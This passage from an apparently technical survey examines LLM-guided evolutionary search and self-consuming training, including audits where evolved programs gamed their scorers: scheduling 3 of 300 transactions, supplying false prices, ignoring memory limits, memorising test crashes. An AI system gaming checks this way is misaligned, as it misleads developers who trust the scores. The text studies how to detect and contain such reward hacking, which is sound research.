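Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, had no such rewards. They split each request into requirements that a language model could judge as met or unmet, then evolved four candidates for three rounds. On a set of software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48% to 62%, but the share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, probably from two projects to one. On two of the other three benchmarks, the judge that guided the evolution also gave the final scores, so a rise there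 could partly reflect its errors. Zhao and colleagues found that the judge's ratings changed little when repeated, but a judge that always overrates the same feature would also be consistent.

These experiments suggest that judges work better when they check concrete requirements than when they rate a general quality such as novelty. But the experiments differ too much to show how much of this advantage comes from the type of question, the amount of evolution or the fit to true rewards.

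### An audit of 600 searches

An evaluator's faults can spread even when it uses no learned model. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They examined 600 runs of evolutionary search, with 40 runs of 200 rounds each for every combination of five tasks and three search methods. GPT-5-mini wrote the candidates, and programs scored them.

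One task was to schedule 300 database transactions to finish quickly. The best program appeared to score 5.06 times as high as the best of many independently written programs. But it had scheduled only three transactions, and the scorer did not check for the other 297. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio for the search method that produced it fell to 1.02.

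In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the same score. The winning program used the exploit in only 3 of the task's 120 runs, so it is very unlikely to have arisen 69 separate times in one run. The programs probably inherited it from earlier ones, although the paper does not trace their descent.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Winning programs affected | Evolution's best score relative to sampling |
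|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | 5.06 → 1.02 |
| Cloudcast, sending data between cloud regions | A false price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 → 1.05 |
| Cloudcast | No data delivered | 2 of 113 | Almost unchanged |
| PRISM, scheduling language model requests | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | Excluded in advance |
| Two geometry problems | Nothing invalid | 0 of 240 | Unchanged |

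Exploits were rare among the winners on most tasks, but people usually run a search several times and keep the best result. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit that beats every legitimate program, the best of 40 runs is an exploit 64% of the time. The two geometry problems had no exploits because their scorers checked that each solution was valid.

Other teams have found similar faults. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes programs that chose which items a language model should keep in its working memory. Two scored highly by keeping everything, because the scorer did not enforce the memory limit. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, one user described a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. The system included an agent that looked for loopholes before each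 search began, but exploits remained common.

### Evolution against independent sampling

After removing the exploits, Oved and colleagues asked whether evolution was worth the tokens it used. A typical comparison gives evolution and independent sampling the same number of candidates. Evolution uses more tokens per candidate because each prompt includes the current program and parts of earlier ones. Its candidates took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the task and method, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts.

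With the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28% higher. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle.

Oved and colleagues report that evolution's advantage, averaged over all 15 combinations, was 9% with equal numbers of candidates and 7% with equal numbers of tokens. The choice of accounting therefore had a modest effect on average, although they conclude that the advantage is often an "accounting artifact". On transaction scheduling, removing the exploits changed the result far more than matching tokens instead of candidates did.

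The comparison also has limits that favour sampling. It ends when the independent samples run out, about a fifth of the way through the recorded evolution. At that point, evolution's scores were still rising, while sampling's had nearly levelled off on most tasks. A ratio of scores is also hard to interpret when both methods are close to the best possible solution, because neither can lead by much.

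Evolution's advantage also depends on the language model, so it is not always small, even on the same task. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two geometry problems. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, evolution's advantage at equal tokens averaged 30%, and on Cloudcast it was between 53% and 59%. The audit of those runs found no transaction-scheduling exploits.

### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

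Re-running programs and checking their outputs directly is the most reliable remedy when the task allows it. Oved and colleagues needed only about six checks per run instead of 200, because they went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if its score would beat that of the best valid program so far.

The check has to test something the original scorer missed. Re-running Cloudcast programs reproduced their false prices exactly, because the simulator calculated prices from data the programs supplied. Only a comparison with the real network data exposed them. Repeating a test on the same inputs also misses programs that have memorised those inputs. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that a perfect score on 30 software security tasks turned out to be an artefact. Another search method repeatedly produced descendants with the test tasks' pattern of crashes written into their code.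 Judging programs on other tasks exposes this memorisation.

Some teams instead discard every result that scores above a ceiling. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), legitimate Cloudcast programs reached about 0.01, while programs that searched for the scoring function and used it to test their own answers typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This method removes large exploits but keeps those that raise the score only slightly, and it would also discard a legitimate program that scored above the ceiling.

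Checking each candidate before it can become a parent is safer than checking only at the end of a search, when the effort spent on an exploit's descendants cannot be recovered. In three of the transaction-scheduling runs, the exploit had filled the whole upper part of the archive, and Oved and colleagues had to exclude those runs.

Ishibashi and colleagues built a check for scorer exploitation into a program-search system called Vesper. After each program is scored, a separate language model agent reads it and bars it from becoming a parent if it appears to exploit the scorer. They tested this on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. Legitimate solutions score about 2.6, but without the check, a search with GPT-5.2-Codex produced scores above ten billion.

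The check flagged 7.8% of that model's programs in one condition and 16.6% in another, but none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The check may therefore matter more for stronger models, although the comparison covers only one problem and two models. A language model also decided which programs to flag, and no separate test measured how many exploits it missed or how many honest programs it rejected.

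The check did not improve the best valid result, despite the paper's conclusion that it helped the stronger model. GPT-5.2-Codex's best valid score was 2.63599 without the check, and 2.63599 and 2.63110 in the two conditions with it. An exploit evidently does not always stop a search from finding a good valid program. The search may have found its best one before the exploit spread, or in the other of the two runs behind each score. Checking also uses tokens, and with the weaker model, which produced no exploits, searches with the check scored slightly lower.

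### Scoring candidates more than once

If scores vary by chance, a lucky candidate can become a parent, just as one that exploits the evaluator can. The lucky candidate's offspring do not inherit its luck, but they do inherit any bad changes it contains. Scoring each candidate several times reduces this problem.

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated world where two groups of agents followed written rules. A language model rewrote one group's rules to do as much harm as possible to the other group, whose rules stayed fixed. A score of 1 meant complete success. With two simulations per candidate set of rules, the score reached 0.87 in the fifth generation but fell to 0.51 by the thirtieth. With five simulations, it was still 0.83 at the end.

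Each result comes from a single run, and the peak with two simulations is probably inflated by luck. Noise was only part of the cause. As the score fell, the rules increasingly included instructions for agents to do productive work, which the score did not reward. Kumar and colleagues attribute this drift partly to the language model's tendencies.

Scoring an output repeatedly does not correct a fault that produces the same wrong score every time, so a schedule with three transactions would have won no matter how many times the scorer ran.

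### Updating the evaluator during the search

When a true test takes hours or days, a system cannot run it on every candidate. Liu and colleagues designed Janus for such tasks. It uses cheap predictors to decide which candidates deserve the true test, and it improves the predictors as results arrive:

1. A language model writes new candidates from parents that have passed the true test.
2. Several predictors estimate each candidate's quality and its chance of being valid.
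3. The system runs the true test on the most promising candidates, and only valid ones can become parents.
4. The results are used to refit the predictors, and the language model also writes new predictors for the system to try.

An overrated candidate can therefore waste a true test, but its predicted score cannot make it a parent. If it proves valid, it enters the population with its true score. This allows Janus to treat uncertainty in the opposite way from caution, the rule that lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs in best-of-n. It ranks candidates by

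w₁vs + w₂vu + w₃d,

where v is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, s its predicted quality, u the predictors' uncertainty and d its distance from the existing kinds of program. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed. Uncertain and unusual candidates get extra credit, because testing them shows where the predictors are wrong. Janus also tests some candidates without ranking them, in case every predictor underrates the same kind.

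Janus decides whether to keep a predictor mainly by how well it identifies the best candidates. It also keeps separate records for different kinds of program, so a predictor can have more influence on the kinds where its recommendations have led to real improvements.

The experiments compared Janus with an ordinary search, which ran the true test on every candidate. The table gives the number of true tests each needed to reach 99% of the ordinary search's final improvement.

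| Task | Ordinary search | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network traffic control | 222 | 100 |
| Layout for separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 |
| Deliveries of perishable stock | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%, and Janus also finished with a better average result on all five tasks. Each figure is based on three runs. Janus used between 1.8 and 4.5 times as many language model tokens per true test, so it is worth using only when the tests are expensive. With a weaker language model on the battery task, it trailed the ordinary search for much of the budget but still finished ahead.

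Letting the predictors evolve raised the final improvement from 5.2% to 6.0% on the network task and from 430% to 656% on the light-separating task. In separate tests on 40 later candidates, the evolved predictors also ranked the best candidates more accurately than the initial predictors did.

These results show that Janus saves tests, but they are weaker evidence of how well it stops errors from spreading. The ordinary search also required candidates to be actually tested before they could become parents, and no experiment removed that requirement from Janus. Running a version of Janus that let candidates become parents on predicted scores alone would show how much the requirement contributes.

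The "true" tests were also simulations. In the battery task, the simulation covered only the first 30 charging cycles at each temperature, and a predictor based on earlier battery data then estimated the total lifetime. If a charging plan exploited an error in this predictor, Janus would treat the plan as validated, and plans descended from it could inherit the error.

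## Keeping several kinds of solution in a population

In an ordinary population, all candidates compete for the same places, so one early success or exploit can take over the population. Several methods restrict this competition so that different kinds of solution can survive and improve together. They differ in how they define a kind and how strongly they protect each one.

### Restricting who competes with whom

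One way is to split the population into islands, separate groups that each select only among their own members. A few members occasionally migrate to another island. Suppose eight islands of 100 members form a ring and select with best-of-2, and every 20 rounds each island sends a copy of its best member to the next. By the takeover formula given earlier, the best design would fill a single population of 800 in about 12 rounds. With islands, it needs seven migrations to reach the last island, which can take 140 rounds. Other designs have longer to improve, but a design that still scores lower than the migrant when it arrives will be lost.

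Systems differ in which candidates migrate between islands. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), the best candidate on each island moves to the neighbouring one. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), a program-search system, bars each island's best program from leaving, which keeps the islands more distinct.

In crowding, which needs no fixed boundaries between kinds of solution, each new candidate competes only with the existing member most like it and replaces that member if the candidate scores higher. A new dart can displace another dart but not a glider, even if darts score much higher than gliders.

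Fitness sharing lets all candidates compete but divides each one's score by the number of similar candidates in the population. In the paper aeroplane example, darts fly ten metres and the first gliders five. If the search picks parents in proportion to these shared scores, the population settles at two darts for every glider, where both kinds have the same shared score. This ratio depends on the scale's zero point. Adding ten points to every original score, for example, would change it to four to three. A learned reward has an arbitrary zero point, so someone has to choose one before its raw scores can be used this way.

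Novelty search describes each candidate by a few numbers, such as a rating of how positive an opinion piece sounds. It adds the candidate to the pool, regardless of quality, if those numbers are far enough from those of its nearest neighbours there. A version tested in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used the 15 nearest neighbours. The pool can fill up with candidates that are merely odd, so some versions also require a minimum quality score.

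A less demanding rule only rejects near-duplicates. The system built by Lange and colleagues compares an embedding of each new program with those of the other programs on its island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. The system does this before running the program, which saves evaluations. But two programs that use the same approach in different code can both pass.

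### A grid of kinds

MAP-Elites, a widely used form of quality-diversity search, gives each kind one protected place. Someone chooses descriptors, such as a story's genre and ending, and divides their possible values into cells. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random candidate from the grid and make a variant of it.
2. Score the variant and find the cell it belongs to.
3. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant, and discard it otherwise.

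Suppose a learned reward uses photographs to predict how many metres paper aeroplanes will fly. The table shows which of six candidates survive if the search keeps the two with the highest scores, and which survive if it uses a grid with one cell per wing type.

| Candidate | Kind | Score | Top two | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dart | 10.0 | Kept | Kept |
| B | Dart | 9.5 | Kept | Dropped |
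| C | Dart | 9.0 | Dropped | Dropped |
| D | Glider | 7.0 | Dropped | Kept |
| E | Glider | 5.0 | Dropped | Dropped |
| F | Ring wing | 4.0 | Dropped | Kept |

The survivors' scores average 9.75 under top-two selection and 7.0 in the grid. If the next variant is a glider scoring 8, it replaces D in the grid, but top-two selection discards it. If the next variant is a dart scoring 9.8, it replaces B under top-two selection, but the grid discards it because A scores higher.

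The usual summary of such an archive is the QD-score, which *GAE* (2026) defines as the sum of the scores in all occupied cells. Here it is 21 for the grid and 10 for the top two, which occupy a single cell. The total depends on where zero is set. Subtracting eight from every score changes the totals to −3 and 2, so the grid looks worse than the top two. The QD-score therefore needs scores with a meaningful zero. Any overrated candidate in the archive also inflates it.

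The grid picks parents evenly from its cells, so two thirds of the budget goes to new variants of gliders and ring wings. That effort is wasted if darts are the best design, but if later gliders can fly twenty metres, this is how the search finds them. A large grid hardly selects at all when the budget is small. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, each run scored 30 candidates and ended with 15 to 20 occupied cells, so at least half of the candidates were still in the archive.

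A grid also preserves only the differences that its descriptors record. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which character was the hero. Many of the stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interact, and the grid did not reward keeping stories that included this interaction.

### Pareto selection

Pareto selection uses several scores per candidate and needs no descriptors. It drops a candidate only if another dominates it, meaning the other is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

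Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use it to evolve the prompts of systems built on language models, with one score for each validation task. The procedure for choosing a parent is as follows:

1. For each task, find the prompts with the highest score.
2. Pool these prompts and remove any that another dominates.
3. Pick one of the rest at random, with odds in proportion to the number of tasks on which it has the top score.

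Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves tasks 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only task 4. A dominates B, so the search picks A three quarters of the time and C one quarter. A greedy search would always pick A and might never learn how to solve task 4. B stays in the pool, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) makes clear, but the search will never pick it as a parent, because A also stays and always dominates it. At the end, the system returns only the prompt with the highest average score, however many kinds the search kept.

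Which prompts survive depends on the tasks. If 100 prompts each have a 1% chance of passing a hard task by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes and joins the pool of parents. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) notes that the method assumes validation gains carry over to unseen examples.

The scores can also be different objectives. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolved adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model to change its behaviour, and scored each one for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It used NSGA-II, which ranks adapters by dominance and breaks ties in favour of those with the most distant neighbours on the three scores. This tie-break is also called crowding, but it differs from the replacement rule described above.

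### What happens without the mechanism

The best test of a mechanism for keeping several kinds of solution is to remove it and change nothing else, and some studies come close to this. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested another source of variety, using different language models to propose the variants.

| Study | Comparison | Score guiding the search | Budget | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
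| Agrawal and colleagues | Pareto selection or best prompt only | Benchmark metrics | 2,426 to 7,051 task runs | Score on unseen tasks |
| *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* | Grid or 100 best texts | Language model judge | 2,000 iterations | Variety, by the same judge |
| Lange and colleagues | Duplicate filter or none | Program | 150 generations in the main run | Best score |
| Donaghy and Rastogi | Four models or four copies of one | Game simulator | About 250 model calls per round | Variety, with smaller gains against unseen opponents |
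| Guo and colleagues | With or without archive or crowding | Learned reward, safety classifier and answer key | 48 GPU-hours | Range of prompts handled well |

Agrawal and colleagues report the clearest gain in independently measured quality, and they changed only how the search picks parent prompts. They ran the prompts on Qwen3 8B, an open language model, and used four benchmarks. HotpotQA and HoVer require combining facts from several documents. IFBench tests instruction following, and PUPA tests whether a system keeps private details from an outside model. The table gives test scores out of 100.

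| Parents | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Best prompt only | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Best four prompts | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Pareto selection | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

Pareto selection roughly doubled the average improvement and came first on all four benchmarks. Keeping the best four prompts did not help, which suggests that keeping prompts with different strengths matters more than keeping a larger number. On IFBench, always evolving the best prompt left the system worse than before, a sign that the search overfitted its validation tasks. However, the results include no margins of error and no measure of how varied the prompts were. Adding a step that merged prompts from separate lines of descent lowered the average over six benchmarks from 54.9 to 52.4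 for Qwen3 8B but raised it from 65.2 to 66.4 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes an early example of a grid in which a language model judges both a text's quality and its kind. The texts were opinion pieces about plant-based food and stories about a spy and a politician. Over five runs per method, the grid had a significantly higher QD-score than a search that kept the 100 texts the judge rated highest. On two of the four tasks, the grid also found the highest-scoring text more often.

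Human readers saw less of an advantage. They rated five texts from each archive without knowing which method had produced them, and gave the grid an average of 3.9 out of 5 for quality and the quality-only search 3.5. But texts sampled independently from a fixed prompt, then sorted into kinds, averaged 4.1. A combined human score for quality and variety was almost the same for the grid (0.772) and the fixed prompt (0.767). Small differences mean little with so few texts, but there is no sign that evolution did better than taking the best independent sample of each kind.

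A test with poems gave a similar result. Over 200 iterations, GPT-4 wrote and judged poems in 25 combinations of genre and tone. The grid's QD-score was 130, against 76 for poems written without guidance. A version of the search that named the genre and tone for each new poem did no better than asking for a random genre and tone each time. If a developer can list the kinds of poem they want and the model can write them on request, the archive may be unnecessary.

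Lange and colleagues tested their duplicate filter on the circle-packing problem from the previous section. They report substantial gains over a search without the filter, but show the results only as curves. Adding the language model judge brought little further improvement. In another test, they chose parents by score but gave lower odds to programs that already had many offspring. This beat a search that always chose the best program as the parent. That search improved quickly and then stalled.

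The paper's results for mixing language models are harder to interpret. The mixtures beat GPT-5-nano alone, but this could be because they include stronger models. The paper also calls the benefit of learning which models to favour slight in one place and significant in another. On a set of programming contests, the search started from another system's solutions, and most of its changes stayed close to them. Islands and a duplicate filter evidently do not ensure that a search tries new approaches.

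Donaghy and Rastogi compared mixed and identical models more carefully, using Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Four linked searches each kept a grid of programs, arranged by how much of the memory a program touched and by its length multiplied by its survival time. After each round, every search sent its best program to the others, which used it as a new opponent and could place it in an empty cell. The searches used either four different models or four copies of one. The baseline was a single search with the same total number of model calls.

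Four different models filled 80.6% of the combined grid, compared with 59.0% for four copies of one model and 63.0% for a single search. The QD-scores were 45.9, 29.9 and 20.5, respectively. One caption in the paper contradicts the table of these results by putting the identical models ahead on QD-score. The share of filled cells is the safer comparison because a program's score also depends on its opponents, which differed between conditions.

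The evolved programs were tested against human-written programs that played no part in the search. The table gives the average peak share of these human-written programs that the evolved programs beat or tied.

| Model | Four different models | Four copies | Single search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
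| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 53.8% | 65.0% |

Dividing the calls among four copies of one model didn't help on average, so the gain did not come from having separate islands. It may not have come entirely from variety either, because Haiku, the weakest model in the four-copies condition, gained most from the mixture, where it received programs from stronger models. Someone who could use the strongest model everywhere would compare the mixture with four copies of Sonnet, and there the mixture led by 2.5 points, well within the variation between runs.

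Guo and colleagues ran 30 repetitions of each condition, far more than the other studies. They kept a population of 32 adapters and an archive of the best adapter for each combination of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty scores. Their main measure was the share of 50 groups of prompts on which accuracy exceeded 60%. Removing the archive lowered this share from 82.5% to 71.2%, and removing crowding lowered it to 70.0%, close to the 68.8% for random search. Accuracy on a preference benchmark also fell, from 75.5% to 73.1% without the archive and to 74.0% without crowding. Responses overlapped more in wording in both cases.

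The archive also supplied partners for combining adapters, so removing it took away both those partners and the protected places. Removing the combination step alone lowered the main measure to 79.0%. The safety test reused the classifier that had guided the search, and no people rated the outputs. The paper's theory adds little support, because its formula gives a minimum of about 33% for the settings used, not the 80% the paper calculates.

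### Whether an archive limits reward hacking

The best argument that keeping several kinds of solution protects against a flawed reward is that an exploit can displace only the solutions it competes with. Suppose the learned reward for paper aeroplanes overrates ring wings. If selection keeps only the two highest-scoring designs, ring wings will soon be the only survivors. In a grid that keeps the best design of each kind, they fill one cell, and accurately scored darts and gliders remain. Someone who notices the flaw can empty that cell and continue from the other designs.

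Selection within each cell is also weaker. Suppose 400 equally good candidates are spread evenly over 25 cells, and their scores contain random errors. The highest score overall is on average 2.97 standard deviations too high, while the highest of the 16 scores in each cell is on average only 1.77 too high. This reduction in error is lost if the user then takes the highest-scoring candidate in the archive. When candidates do differ in quality, weaker selection also improves quality less.

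The argument against keeping several kinds of solution is that many exploits work for every kind. If the reward adds three metres to any plane made of glossy paper, the best darts, gliders and ring wings will all be glossy. The grid still looks varied, but every plane in it exploits the reward.

A grid may only slow such an exploit down. Suppose 20 cells are occupied and one holds an exploit that scores higher than every honest solution. If 30% of its offspring keep the exploit and each of these lands in a random cell, the exploit takes over all 20 cells after about 470 new candidates on average. In an ordinary population of 20, where each new exploit replaces an honest member, this takes about 240. The exploit would spread more slowly through the grid if offspring usually stayed in their parent's cell. OpenEvolve uses a grid, according to *GAE*, but the copying through prompts described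 earlier can still spread an exploit between cells.

Under Pareto selection, a candidate with the highest score on any one objective cannot be dominated unless another candidate ties with it on that objective. A candidate that gets the sole highest score by exploiting one of several learned rewards therefore always remains a possible parent, however bad it is on everything else.

The experiments give more support to the argument against. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* compared searches that started from hand-written examples with searches that started from texts the model had written itself. The judge's QD-scores were comparable, but humans rated quality at 3.9 with the hand-written examples and 2.2 without them. Texts across the grid had drifted towards whatever the judge overrated. The judge's scores followed human ratings over most of their range, but not between 0.995 and 1,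 where a search that keeps the highest-scoring texts ends up.

The researchers also tried a cruder evaluator, which scored texts by how close their embeddings were to a description of the desired text. The highest-scoring texts became near-copies of that description. In otherwise identical searches, human ratings averaged 1.7 with this evaluator and 3.2 with the language model judge.

*AI Finds A Way (2026)* describes a similar case from safety testing. Samvelyan and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe answers, with a reward model to recognise such answers. The search also found prompts whose safe answers the reward model misclassified as unsafe. The researchers addressed this by replacing the score with a judge that compares answers, which proved harder to exploit, rather than by using a finer grid. Islands did not prevent the exploits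 that AlphaEvolve users reported in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, and Ishibashi and colleagues tried to remedy exploits by checking each program rather than by adding variety.

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used a grid to look for exploits. They started from correct solutions to school mathematics problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised a process reward model's score. The grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five edit sizes. With 45 attempts per problem, MAP-Elites found exploits in 10 cells, while a search for the single worst exploit found them in three. Random edits did slightly better than MAP-Elites, with exploits in 12 cells. A grid can evidently hold many forms of exploit at once, which is useful in an audit but harmful in an ordinary search.

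Most of the exploits worked by adding steps that score well, which raises the average over all steps. Using the lowest step score instead of the average reduced the number of exploits from 44 to one. On harder problems, 19 exploits remained, though their effects were much smaller. Shihab and Afrin also show that a nearly complete audit can miss severe flaws. After they repaired 96% of the cells in a simulated grid of 576, the worst remaining flaw was still 62% as severe as the worst original one.

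When a model also sorts candidates into kinds, a search can exploit its sorting errors too. Suppose a classifier mistakes one dart in 100 for a ring wing. A misfiled dart that scores 9 replaces a real ring wing that scores 4. After 200 new darts, there is an 87% chance that at least one has entered the wrong cell. The grid then appears to hold three kinds when it holds only two. Misfiled candidates displace the real members of a kind more easily when those members score low, so the rare kinds that the grid is supposed to protect are the most exposed.

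In the human study for *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the language model and a human reader put a text in the same one of three categories 73% of the time, as often as two human readers agreed. When both readers agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time. An 18% error rate is acceptable for sorting texts but large for a search that keeps only the highest-scoring text in each cell. Programmed descriptors avoid misjudgments, but a solution that is itself a program can still move to another cell without changing its approach, for example by adding code that does nothing. A second classifier not used in the search can check the final archive with one call per cell.

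## Training the next model on selected outputs

In evolutionary search, the language model that writes the variants usually stays the same from round to round. Developers can also train the model on the selected variants and use the new model to write the next round's variants.

This loop can arise without anyone planning it. The image service Midjourney shows users four images per request, and users enlarge the one they like best. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, so anyone who trains an image model on it is training on another model's selected outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when such training continues round after round:

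1. The current model generates K candidates.
2. A person or a learned reward picks one of them at random, with odds proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's score.
3. Many such picks form a training set, and the developer fits the next model to it.
4. The new model generates the next candidates.

Step 2 is soft best-of-n with a temperature of 1, and for K = 2 it is the Bradley–Terry formula. The training step uses only the winning candidates, without their scores.

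### What each round does to the model

Suppose the model gives an output x the probability p(x). Among K candidates, x appears K·p(x) times on average. Each copy wins with a probability of exp r(x) divided by the sum of exp r over all the candidates. If K is large, that sum is close to K times the model's average of exp r, so K cancels. If the next model fits the winners exactly, its probabilities are

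pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp r(x) / Eₜ[exp r],

where Eₜ is the average over the model's outputs after t rounds. Each round therefore multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the total to one. After t rounds, the probability of x is proportional to

p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)).

As noted earlier, maximising a learned reward minus a KL penalty also reweights outputs exponentially. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the original model, the objective for any model p equals

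β log Z − β KL(p‖p\*),

where p\*(x) is proportional to p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. The first term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = p\*. Comparing exponents gives β = 1/t. Ten rounds of the loop are thus equivalent to maximising reward with a KL penalty of 0.1, and a hundred rounds to a penalty of 0.01. A developer who keeps the loop running weakens the penalty every round, even without changing any setting.

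In the limit of many candidates, t rounds also match a single round of soft best-of-n with a temperature of 1/t. With few candidates, the results can differ greatly, because a single selection among K candidates makes an output at most K times as likely, while t rounds can make it up to Kᵗ times as likely. For example, ten rounds of choosing between two candidates can multiply a rare flaw's probability by up to 1,024.

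### An example with a flawed reward

Suppose half of a model's answers are vague, 40% are careful, and 10% contain an invented quotation. The learned reward is 0 for vague answers, 1 for careful answers, and 2 for answers with an invented quotation. The true reward is 1 for careful answers and 0 for the rest. The table shows the loop with many candidates per choice.

| Rounds | Vague | Careful | Invented quotation | Learned reward | True reward | Effective number |
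|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 1.10 | 0.47 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6% | 33% | 61% | 1.56 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1% | 16% | 83% | 1.82 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 3% | 97% | 1.97 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

After one round, every summary figure has improved. Variety has increased because the flawed answers, once rare, are now common, so answers are split more evenly among the three kinds. The effective number first drops below its starting value in round two, and by then true reward has too. A developer who monitored only the learned reward and variety would have had no reason to stop before then.

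Weaker selection delays the decline. If each choice is between only two candidates, true reward in this example rises to 0.52 after three rounds and is still 0.39 after five. True reward still falls to zero eventually, because each round of selection increases the proportion of flawed answers.

### Why variation runs out

The loop can raise the reward only while the model's outputs differ in reward. With many candidates per choice, the average of exp r changes in one round by exactly

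Varₜ(exp r) / Eₜ[exp r],

where Varₜ is the variance over the model's outputs. In the first round of the example, this raises the average from 2.33 to 3.83. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the increase is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest value of exp r.

The average can't exceed that highest value, so the sum of the increases is limited. Each increase is at least a fixed fraction of the current variance, so the variance must shrink towards zero, though not necessarily in every round. In the example, the variance of the learned reward itself rises from 0.44 to 0.52 after the first round, then falls to 0.03 by the fifth.

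Outputs can still differ when the variance in reward is zero. Each round multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop ends with the original model's distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Suppose a model draws 60% arch bridges, 20% suspension bridges and 20% girder bridges, and the reward gives arch and suspension bridges the same top score. The loop removes the girder bridges and settles at 75% arch and 25% suspension. Unlike the earlier system, which always returned the first of several tied candidates, this loop chooses among them at random.

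The tie has to be exact, however. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that an arbitrarily small error in the reward can change the final distribution completely. If suspension bridges score 0.01 lower than arch bridges, they eventually disappear. But the ratio of arch to suspension bridges grows by only 1% a round and takes about 69 rounds to double, so this error matters little to a developer who runs five or ten rounds.

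### Tests on images

Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. They started with an image generator trained on 50,000 of the photographs. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and they selected 2,500 for further training. They based the selection on scores from a learned image classifier that was right on 92% of test photographs.

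In one experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane. Over ten rounds, the model's output collapsed to planes, as the theory predicts. In another, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward did not favour any class by design, but the class shares grew increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward meant to measure only image clarity would reduce variety in the same way if one subject were easier to assess and so scored higher.

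Someone inspecting images one at a time could miss the collapse, because the individual images did not seem to get worse. Precision, which estimates the share of generated images that look like real ones, rose in all the experiments. But FID, a standard measure of how much the generated and real collections differ, also rose sharply. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this increase mostly to the unequal class shares.

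People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated this by moving a user's preferences slightly towards the model's average output after each round of the loop. When the user initially preferred planes, the share of plane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. The model moved towards cats instead when the user started out preferring them. If users come to like what they see most often, an early advantage can become permanent.

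The loop in these experiments optimised a classifier's scores, with no separately defined true reward to compare them with. The experiments are good evidence of narrowing but provide little evidence about reward hacking.

### What real data guarantees

The usual remedy is to mix real data, or outputs from the original model, into every training set. If a share α of the data comes from a fixed source p₀, the update becomes

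pₜ₊₁(x) = α p₀(x) + (1 − α) sₜ(x),

where sₜ is the distribution of the selected outputs. The fixed source guarantees each output a probability of at least α p₀(x), so nothing the source contains can disappear.

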